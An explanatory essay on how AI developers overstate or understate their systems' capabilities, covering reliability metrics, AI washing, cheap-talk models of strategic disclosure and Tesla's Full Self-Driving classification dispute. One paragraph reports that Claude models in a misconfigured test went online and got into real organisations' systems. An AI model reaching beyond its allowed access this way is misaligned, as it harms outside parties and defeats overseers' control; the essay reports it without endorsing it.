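# How AI developers overstate and understate what their systems can do

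## What does it mean to overstate or understate an AI system's capabilities?

AI developers describe their systems to buyers, investors, regulators, courts and workers. Most of these people cannot examine a system themselves, so they depend on the developer's description. Developers do not always give each audience the same description. Tesla, for example, sold an option called "Full Self-Driving" but told a regulator that the same software was driver assistance, which a human must supervise at all times.

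A description overstates a system when it leads its audience to believe the system is more capable, reliable or autonomous than the evidence supports. It understates a system when it leads its audience to believe the system is less capable, autonomous or dangerous than the evidence supports. Both definitions depend on what people come to believe, so a statement can be accurate word for word and still mislead. Neither requires an intent to mislead, which is usually harder to prove.

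### Capability, reliability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. Reliability is how dependably it does so, and autonomy is how far it works without human involvement. In everyday speech, people use "can" for all three, so a true statement about one may mislead listeners about another.

Suppose a system gets 95% of single steps right, and a job takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing the job is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A seller who advertises "95% accuracy" is therefore right about the steps but misleads most buyers about the job. Even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

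Real systems do not follow this arithmetic closely. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on jobs that run through APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks on average. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues, who work at the software company Postman, offer two likely reasons. Their grading of the chains did not re-check every intermediate step, and a model that handles the early part of a job tends to handle the later part too. Even so, GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of the long jobs, and a reader who saw only the 94.9% figure would probably expect fewer failures.

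In the same experiment, Wan and colleagues ran each task five times, and the scores depended heavily on how successes were counted. When one success in five attempts was enough, the models all scored between 85% and 92%. When all five attempts had to succeed, they scored between 42% and 86%. A developer could truthfully quote the first set of scores as evidence of what its model can do, but a customer whose software issues refunds or deletes records needs the model to succeed on the first attempt.

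In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap using a different measure. Working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, they introduced the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon at the usual 50% would have a horizon of only 10 to 15 minutes at 80%.

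Researchers have looked for a formula that converts one such figure into another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents (systems that take actions, such as running code, as well as answering questions) fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curve of success rate against task length, which underlies both conclusions, cannot settle the question. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao's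 analysis of METR's older data on five frontier models (general-purpose models near the most capable of their time) suggests that the rate rises, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. Claims about how agents perform on long tasks therefore need to be based on tests of long tasks.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields: whether a system gives the same result when repeated, whether it withstands faults and rewording, whether its confidence tracks its success, and how much harm its failures do. The researchers tested 15 models released over 24 months and found large gains in accuracy but small gains in overall reliability, though some components, such as calibrated confidence, improved noticeably. They used only two benchmarks,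 with one software setup for each, but their broader point still holds. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable as a replacement for that person.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. On this view, developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. They can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple chore. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes much the same distinction for organisations that deploy agents, between what an agent can do and what they allow it to do. However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note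 that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon describes how hard a task is for a human, not how long an AI system can work alone. People can easily misread an eight-hour horizon as eight hours of autonomous work. According to the paper, agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

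### How descriptions reach people

The first description of a product that most people see is its name, which has no qualifications attached. Advertisements add further claims. In one typical case from *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026), a company rebrands a set of fixed rules as "AI-powered". In another, a company advertises a service with humans in the loop as fully autonomous with "99% accuracy".

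Demonstrations persuade because viewers see the system do the task, but a video of one successful run looks the same whether the system succeeds every time or once in five attempts.

Test scores look more objective. Developers publish them in announcements and in system cards, which are reports on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. The problem tends to be how developers describe the scores. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) describes how companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim a broad ability such as "reasoning". It recommends establishing exactly what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. A score on arithmetic problems supports the claim that a model will serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent.

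Contracts and official filings are usually more restrained than advertisements. A contract sets out what the developer promises and disclaims, and a false statement in a filing can bring penalties, so lawyers tend to put the qualifications in these documents. Customers who read only the advertisement don't see them.

A company can also overstate or understate a system by leaving something out. It overstates the system if it does not mention the staff who correct the output, and understates it if it omits a test in which the model did something dangerous. Omissions don't always mislead, but they do when the audience has reason to assume that a missing warning or result means there was nothing to report.

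### From lies to honest mistakes

A lie is the clearest case because the speaker knows the statement is false. Selective truth is more common and harder to identify, because each statement is accurate but the selection misleads, as when a developer quotes only the best of five attempts. Puffery is praise so vague that the law assumes no reasonable person relies on it. "The smartest assistant ever" is puffery, while "completes your tax return without review" is a claim that someone can check. Protzmann writes in *AI Washing and the Law* that regulators, competitors and litigants now pursue claims about AI that they once dismissed as marketing puffery.

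An executive who promises a feature by next year may believe it. That is optimism about the future, and it becomes something worse only if the executive had good reason to know better. People also make honest errors about what systems can do now, even when they are careful and have no product to sell. METR (2026) found a modelling mistake in its own calculations, and correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. People can also underestimate AI systems. On 14 January 2026, when the best time horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

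These can all look alike to an outsider. Motive doesn't settle which one it is, because a company's staff may sincerely believe a claim that also helps its sales. Evidence about what the speaker knew at the time helps to tell them apart.

Internal documents are the best evidence that a company knew a claim was wrong. If engineers reported that a feature failed half its tests and the advertisement appeared a week later, honest error becomes hard to argue. These documents still need careful reading, because people in large companies disagree, and one worried email does not establish what the company as a whole believed. The next best evidence is contradictory statements to two audiences, which show that somebody in the company knew of the more cautious description. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the audiences asking different questions or one department not knowing what another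 had written, but it becomes less plausible if the company continues to make both statements after the contradiction is pointed out. Corrections made only under pressure, after a lawsuit or a regulator's letter, are weaker evidence, because a company may have learned of the error late or given way to avoid a fight. A series of such corrections, all to errors that favoured the company, is stronger evidence than any single one.

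### What "AI washing" means

Writers on corporate exaggeration often use the term "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the practice of making false environmental claims. They disagree about what the term covers. *Towards Conceptualizing AI Washing* (Strunk, Nissen and colleagues, 2026) observes that most descriptions offer little beyond the analogy with greenwashing.

The most common definition covers only exaggeration. Elsayed defines AI washing as exaggerating, misrepresenting or falsely claiming AI capabilities to gain a reputational or financial advantage. Protzmann, an attorney at the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, defines it as exaggerating or misrepresenting a product's AI capabilities, but doesn't mention motive. A company that honestly misjudged its product would therefore fall under Protzmann's definition but probably not under Elsayed's.

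Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, widen the term to cover companies that understate their AI as well as those that overstate it, whether to promote their products or to avoid scrutiny. They call overstating "deceptive boasting" and understating "deceptive denial". Their example of boasting is Coca-Cola, which said it had co-created a drink with AI but gave no real account of how. Their example of denial is UnitedHealth, which denied using AI in decisions on insurance coverage although it had acquired a firm known for predictive software. They say only that the claims may plausibly have diverged from reality, so neither case is a proven misstatement.

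This wider definition is more useful for comparing companies because it does not assume that they always want to look more advanced than they are. But both of its types concern whether a company uses AI at all, so neither covers a developer that openly sells a powerful model while playing down what the model can do. "AI" also has no uniform legal definition, as the International Trademark Association (INTA) points out, which makes it difficult to call a borderline claim to "use AI" false.

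In a third usage, the term describes companies that blame AI for unrelated layoffs. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive used it this way.

### The baseline problem

Judging whether a claim overstates or understates what a system can do requires an independent measure of its capabilities. Such a measure exists for a car's fuel consumption, but the measures available for AI systems are incomplete and quickly go out of date.

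A benchmark may not measure the ability it is named for. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks that shared a label, while safety tests with the same label often ranked them differently. One popular test of social bias, often the only bias test that developers report, correlated more closely with the reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A company can therefore publish an accurate score under an established label that the score does not support.

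Tests also become less useful as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found nearly half saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close together near the top of the range for the test to separate them. Saturation was worse in older benchmarks, and keeping the questions secret did little to prevent it. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but METR (2026) reported that the larger set was nearly saturated too by February. Its 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which upset Cotra's forecast, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to fix an upper limit. METR's data therefore could not have refuted an advertisement that claimed ten hours or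 one that claimed fifty.

In May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it brought in longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Results now depend heavily on the kind of task. Models kept improving at work a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but when METR had them design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

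In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside each company. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts greatly exaggerate AI capabilities. That may be right about messy office work, but the benchmarks use tidy tasks and the internal figures cover untidy ones, so both could be roughly correct for the tasks they measure. The internal figures also come from the developers, so they are not an independent check on developers' claims.

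Anyone who claims that a company has overstated or understated a system's capabilities therefore has to specify the tasks, the success rate, the date, and who did the measuring. Where no good measure exists, an outsider can still compare the company's statements with each other. If the company gives two audiences incompatible accounts of the same version of a system, at least one of those accounts is wrong.

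## Why would a developer describe one system differently to different audiences?

Investors use a developer's description of its system to decide what the company is worth, regulators use it to decide which rules apply to the company, and courts use it to decide who pays after an accident. A description that helps the developer with one decision can hurt it with another. A strategic misstatement serves the developer's interest with a particular audience, whereas an honest mistake may help or harm the developer. Economists have worked out when a speaker in this position has reason to tell the truth and when listeners should believe what the speaker says.

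### What each audience rewards

Investors mostly reward overstatement, because they pay for future growth. A company that seems close to automating an occupation can sell its shares for more than one with a useful office tool. Securities law punishes false claims, though often years later, and also requires companies to disclose risks. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026, it devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the same filing, the founders presented the company as a way to realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. A long list of risks also protects a company, because it is harder to sue for concealing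 a danger it has disclosed. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (AP, 2026) raises the possibility that public warnings also serve political and financial aims.

Overstating what a product can do helps the developer sell it. After the sale, customers who can cancel or decline to renew may do so if the product falls short, but a one-time buyer has little power to punish the developer. Once the product is in use, the developer also has reason to stress its limits, so that customers bear the blame for errors they failed to check for. The same customer may therefore see a confident advertisement and then read in the terms of service that users should verify everything.

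A single regulator can give a developer reasons to both overstate and understate what the same product can do. When legal duties begin at a regulatory threshold, such as a level of autonomy or computing power, developers have a reason to understate. But a company that needs approval for software that reads medical scans has to persuade the regulator that the software works, so it is tempted to overstate the software's reliability. It may also be tempted to understate how much the software can do without a doctor, if more autonomy would bring stricter rules.

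In court, a developer's interest depends on who is suing. If an injured user sues, it helps the developer to describe the system as a tool that the user should have supervised. If shareholders sue over exaggerated claims, it helps to defend those claims or argue that they were puffery. Contradictions are also easier to expose in court than in front of most other audiences, because the opposing side can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath.

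A developer's incentives with workers, recruits and rivals are easier to infer than to document. Workers who fear for their jobs may resist new software, which gives the developer a reason to understate what it can do. An employer negotiating wages, however, might want them to think they could soon be replaced. Recruits tend to want to work on the best systems, so overstatement helps attract them, although they can check the claims soon after they start. Overstatement may also discourage a rival from entering a market, and understatement may keep it from copying a promising method.

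Governments regulate AI systems, buy them and fund research. A company that wants a defence contract, or help against foreign competitors, has reason to make its systems sound powerful. The same description works against the company when officials are considering restrictions. Dramatic claims can also annoy the people they are meant to impress. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and the White House regarded the industry's leaders as a political liability in October 2026.

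### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and is not bound by it, and listeners cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows something and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. If their interests differ, then in equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its behaviour, the speaker indicates only a range that contains the truth.

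Suppose a developer knows its system's true score on a scale from 0 to 100, and a customer considers every score equally likely. The customer wants to act on the true score, but the developer wants the customer to act as if the score were 10 points higher. If the customer believed exact figures, a developer with a score of 60 would report 70. The customer would expect this and subtract 10, so the developer would add 20 instead, and exact figures would soon give the customer no information about the true score.

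A developer can still have reason to tell the truth if its reports are vague. If "low" means a score below 30 and "high" means one above 30, a customer who hears "low" acts on the average of that range, 15, and one who hears "high" acts on 65. A developer with a score of exactly 30 wants the customer to act on 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either report. With a lower score it does better by reporting "low", and with a higher score by reporting "high", so it tells the truth in both cases. If the developer wanted the customer to act on a number 25 or more points above the true score, even these two reports would not be credible. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that talk can carry more information when the two sides' interests are closer.

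The customer in this example knows what the developer wants, and so is not fooled. Some of the harm falls on developers with accurate news, who cannot get anyone to believe the details. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that few people really trust the AI industry. The theory predicts this distrust, although past broken promises could also have caused it.

### Two audiences at once

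In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) extended the analysis to a speaker who can address two listeners separately or together. In their model, the speaker is one of two types, and each listener chooses between two actions. For AI, suppose a developer's system is either weak or strong, and only the developer knows which. Investors prefer strong systems, but a regulator imposes heavier duties on those systems.

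The numbers below are invented. Each is what the developer gains by telling the truth instead of posing as the other type, if the audience would believe either claim.

| | Investors | Regulator | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak developer | −4 | +5 | +1 |
| Strong developer | +4 | −3 | +1 |

In private, the weak developer tells investors it is strong, because honesty would lower its payoff by 4, and the strong developer tells the regulator it is weak, because honesty would lower its payoff by 3. Each tells its other audience the truth. Investors therefore hear "strong" from both developers and the regulator hears "weak" from both, so neither audience learns which developer is which.

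If the developer has to make a single public statement, it must weigh both audiences. By being honest, the weak developer loses 4 with investors but gains 5 with the regulator, while the strong one gains 4 with investors and loses 3 with the regulator. Both come out ahead by 1, so both tell the truth, and the audiences can believe them. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". Their example is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. In general, each type's total gain from honesty across the two audiences must be at least zero.

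Whether a developer is honest in public depends on the sizes of the gains. If the regulator's duties become lighter, so that being known as weak is worth only 3 to the weak developer instead of 5, its total falls to −1 and it would overstate its system to everyone. If that gain stays at 5 but investors become less interested in strong systems, so that the strong developer gains only 2 from their knowing the truth, the strong developer's total is −1 and it would understate its system to everyone.

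However, the audiences in the model know these incentives. When one type of developer would lie, the audiences ignore the statement and act on what they already believed. The model therefore explains why a developer is tempted to misstate, but a misstatement only misleads people who haven't thought about the developer's motives. Professional investors and regulators probably think about those motives more than someone reading a product page does.

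The presence of one audience can also make a speaker less credible to another. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that could speak credibly to investors in private but would always try to scare off a rival thinking of entering its business. The rival can learn something from the firm's public statements if raising money matters more to the firm, but if keeping the rival out matters more, investors can't believe those statements either. In this model, which has only two types of speaker, a speaker with reason to be honest with each listener in private always has reason to be honest in public too. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third type and found cases in which information can flow to the listeners in private but no public statement is credible. Making developers speak publicly therefore doesn't always make them more truthful.

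A developer may also prefer to reveal nothing. Suppose investors fear missing a success, so they will fund the developer unless convinced that it is weak. Suppose also that the regulator does not want to burden a small company, so it will impose light duties unless convinced that the developer is strong. With the numbers in the table, a weak developer that reveals nothing gets 5 and a strong one gets 4, because investors treat both as strong and the regulator treats both as weak. Each would get only 1 from an honest public statement. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that in such a case the speaker may refuse to speak in public but still make meaningless statements in private.

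There is some evidence that real speakers respond to a second audience. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran cheap-talk games in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding an audience changed communication with the first. In an older case from corporate accounting, firms could reduce their taxes during the inflation of the 1970s by switching to an accounting method that reported lower profits, but they were reluctant to do so, which puzzled many economists. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the firms also wanted the stock market to think their profits were high. The case suggests that a firm may pay to impress one audience when both see the same figure, although it is not cheap talk, because the reported profit directly determines the tax.

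### Why silence should give a developer away

Developers can prove some of their claims, for example with test logs or a live trial. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from situations in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. In those situations, the audience ought to be able to learn something from a speaker's silence.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or say "at least three apples", but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst that is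 consistent with the statement, so the seller does best by giving the exact number.

Economists call this argument "unravelling". The seller with the best product discloses its quality. If the seller with the next best product then stays silent, buyers will think that product is worse than it is, so that seller discloses too, and so on down to the worst. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. Buyers treat anything he withholds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so his best strategy is full disclosure.

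Applied to AI, the argument implies that investors should suspect a poor score when a developer does not publish its model's result on a well-known coding test. Similarly, a regulator should suspect that a model can help someone make a weapon if the developer publishes nothing on the subject. In practice, developers often leave results out without their audiences drawing either conclusion.

### Why silence often reveals little

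One reason is that disclosure can give secrets to rivals. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) presents a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, in which a manager reveals information only if it is good enough to justify the cost. Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and proving the value costs 20. A company worth 40 would be left with 20 after proving it. If all companies worth less than 40 stay silent, investors will value a silent company at the average, which is also 20. Companies worth more than 40 therefore disclose and those worth less do not, so a silent company could be worthless or fairly good.

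An AI developer can have a similar reason for silence if a detailed test report would show competitors how it trained a model. But outsiders have difficulty telling a real secret from an excuse. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem (2026)* argues that claims of trade secrecy can shield conduct that goes against the public interest. It adds that the benefits of disclosure may outweigh the harms even when the concern about secrecy is justified. Giving outside evaluators confidential access can reduce those harms.

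Unravelling also fails when nobody can verify the claim. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients cannot easily check this because "best" is too vague. Some precise claims about AI are also hard to verify. A developer can prove that a model can complete a dangerous task by showing a successful run, but failed runs do not prove that it cannot, because a better test might have brought out the ability.

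Milgrom assumes that buyers can detect when a salesman is withholding information, but people outside an AI company often do not know which tests it ran. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A developer that runs fifty benchmarks and advertises five is in much the same position, but readers can make the buyer's assumption about the other forty-five only if they know those benchmarks were run.

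Even people who know that a speaker has withheld something may not be suspicious enough. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they received repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, so they had good reason to withhold. Customers choosing an AI product may get even less feedback than these receivers did, since they seldom learn which results a developer left out.

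Silence can also be the safest choice for a speaker who does not know which audience will act on a disclosure. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), give the example of a firm unsure whether its disclosure will reach investors or a regulator. If the two want opposite things, disclosing an extreme result is risky, because one audience will react very well and the other very badly. A firm that dislikes risk may therefore disclose middling results and withhold extreme ones in either direction. Bond and Zeng cite research on business schools which found that top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middle-ranked schools the most likely, though top schools may feel less need to advertise. If AI developers behave as Bond and Zeng describe, a missing test result could mean that the model did unusually well.

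### How well the models fit AI developers

Statements to one audience often reach another, although the two-audience model separates private statements from public ones. Anyone can read an advertisement or a share filing, and reporters sometimes obtain letters to regulators. Product launches and policy debates also overlap. *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release new products around the time of a meeting on AI in Washington.

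The risk of a leak makes lying less attractive, but it may have to be large to deter a lie. In the example above, the weak developer gains 4 by lying to investors. If the lie reaches the regulator and the regulator believes it, the developer loses the 5 it would have gained from being known as weak. Lying therefore benefits the developer on average unless the chance of a leak is at least 80%. For the strong developer, which gains 3 by lying to the regulator and risks losing 4 with investors, the threshold is 75%. If a leak also brought a penalty of 5 for contradictory statements, the thresholds would fall to 40% and about 33%, so such penalties can deter lies even when leaks are fairly unlikely.

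AI developers' statements can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that the investigation could turn the companies' voluntary safety statements into evidence against them. That would make false statements riskier, but it could also persuade lawyers to recommend vaguer or fewer statements.

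The models assume that the speaker knows the truth, but AI developers often don't. Brinsa describes tests in which Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in the setup had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after a competitor's disclosure led it to check its records. Anthropic had described its own tests incorrectly without trying to deceive anyone.

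In the models, a system is also simply weak or strong. In practice, a developer can truthfully tell investors that a system can do a job and tell a regulator that a person must supervise it, because a system that can do a job may not do it reliably. The two statements conflict only if the developer leads investors to believe that the system needs no supervision, or leads the regulator to believe that it cannot do the job.

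Finally, different people speak for a company. Its sales staff see successful demonstrations and its safety researchers look for failures, so they can sincerely disagree about the same system. They also have different personal incentives. The salesman in Milgrom's model earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold, so he benefits from a sale even if the customer later regrets it. Managers decide who speaks to whom, and they may send enthusiasts to investors and cautious lawyers to regulators. The company will then give two different accounts even if everyone believes what they say, and it has little incentive to reconcile them while both help it.

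## What does driving automation show about product names?

Regulators, judges and academics have argued for years over whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" drives itself, as the name implies, or only assists a driver, as Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles. As a result, outsiders know more about this name than about most other AI product names. The argument depends on a technical standard that sorts driving systems into levels, and carmakers choose which level to claim for their own systems.

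### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes J3016, the standard that divides driving automation into six levels. The levels depend on how the system and the human share the work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. The upper levels also depend on who performs the "fallback", or brings the car to a safe state when something fails.

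| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times and intervenes when necessary |
| 3 | Drives, in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives and handles the fallback, in certain conditions | Need not take over in those conditions |
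| 5 | Drives and handles the fallback wherever a human could drive | Need not take over |

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems". A Level 2 car may complete a whole trip without the driver touching the controls, but the driver must still watch for anything the system misses. At Level 3, the driver can wait for a request to take over. At Level 4, the system keeps driving even if the human does not respond appropriately, according to Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply from Level 3 upwards.

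A driving feature's level depends on its "production design intent", meaning how its maker intends the finished product to work, though people often treat the levels as grades of quality. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines roles by what the design expects, "not necessarily" by what people and systems actually do. A prototype that its maker intends to drive alone is therefore Level 4 even if a test driver has to take over every few minutes. A very reliable system is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for constant supervision.

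Under SAE J3016, the manufacturer determines a system's level and defines its proper use. The US government took the same approach in 2016. Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that manufacturers were to classify their own systems, and that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, would advise them if it disagreed. But a regulator cannot tell what a manufacturer intends by watching a car on the road, so it has to rely largely on what the company says. Tesla said different things to its customers and to the DMV.

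### What Tesla told buyers and the DMV

Tesla has used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. It also claimed on its website that cars sold from October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla advertised an option named "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021 and described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

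Tesla's website also said that using the features without supervision would depend on making them far more reliable than human drivers, and on regulators' approval. A careful reader could therefore work out that the car did not yet drive itself.

Tesla was already letting selected customers test FSD beta, whose main feature it called City Streets. In a letter to the DMV in November 2020, Tesla wrote that City Streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability" and did not make it autonomous under the DMV's rules. In a second letter, in December, it also described the planned final release as Level 2. Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never Be Full Self-Driving* pointed out that many people expected the option, which then cost $10,000, to become a system that would at least let drivers stop watching the road.

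The classification affected which rules Tesla had to follow. California requires one permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads and another to deploy them, and it restricts who may act as a test driver. The DMV initially considered FSD beta to be outside these rules, so Tesla could expand the programme to ordinary customers without complying with them.

### Was the beta really Level 2?

Koopman (2021), in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?*, argued that Tesla had to choose which level its Full Self-Driving (FSD) feature was. If Tesla intended a human always to supervise FSD, it was Level 2, and advertising that led customers to expect more might get the company into trouble with consumer-protection authorities. If Tesla intended the finished product to drive without supervision, it was Level 4, and the rules for testing such systems applied.

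Koopman, who researches vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, then examined Tesla's letters with William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. In JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), they concluded that the beta was Level 4, or at least Level 3. They began with Tesla's own description, which covered whole trips, in "almost all circumstances", with no action by the person in the driver's seat. This matches the definition of Level 4 almost phrase by phrase. The beta's need for supervision did not lower its level, because under J3016 a test driver's presence does not turn a Level 4 feature into a Level 2 one. If Tesla expected its eventual customers to handle the fallback, the feature would drop only to Level 3, which California also regulates.

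Widen and Koopman then applied California's rules, which allow only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or "designees" to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Under the regulations, a designee drives the manufacturer's vehicle, but Tesla's roughly 2,000 beta users drove their own cars. Widen and Koopman inferred that these customers were not legally testers, so Tesla had in effect deployed an autonomous vehicle, apparently without applying for the necessary permit. In the abstract of a longer paper, *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), they wrote that Tesla's self-classification "avoids this supervision".

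They also argued that Tesla had never unambiguously told the DMV that the beta itself was Level 2. The November letter described what the car could currently do, but the levels depend on what the manufacturer intends the system to do. The December letter referred to a "final release", which Tesla could postpone indefinitely. This part of their argument is weaker, because most readers would take the letters as a claim that the feature was Level 2, even if the wording didn't strictly commit Tesla to that.

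Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) that the rules applied even though FSD was functionally driver assistance, as Tesla had told the DMV. He distinguished a system's functional level, what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD's name showed that Tesla was aiming for automated driving.

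Smith argued that California's rules must cover systems of this kind. The legislature wrote rules for autonomous vehicles with a human test driver on board, and those rules would cover no vehicles if human supervision made a vehicle non-autonomous. Unlike Widen and Koopman, Smith thought that the beta customers could count as test drivers designated by Tesla. The company had selected them and told them to pay constant attention because the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

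Smith's evidence included the product's name. In 2016 Smith criticised Uber for testing "self-driving" cars in California without following the rules, but did not clearly put Tesla's Autopilot in the same category, partly because Tesla did not then call it self-driving. By 2021 Tesla was using that term too.

Tesla had a reasonable reply to both analyses. As Smith acknowledged, the version of J3016 that California's regulations cited did not include the sentence about test drivers. The standard also assigns levels to features, not whole cars, so Tesla could say that City Streets was a Level 2 product and that a driverless feature would come later. But that argument would require Tesla to accept that the software its customers were using under the name "Full Self-Driving" was never meant to be self-driving.

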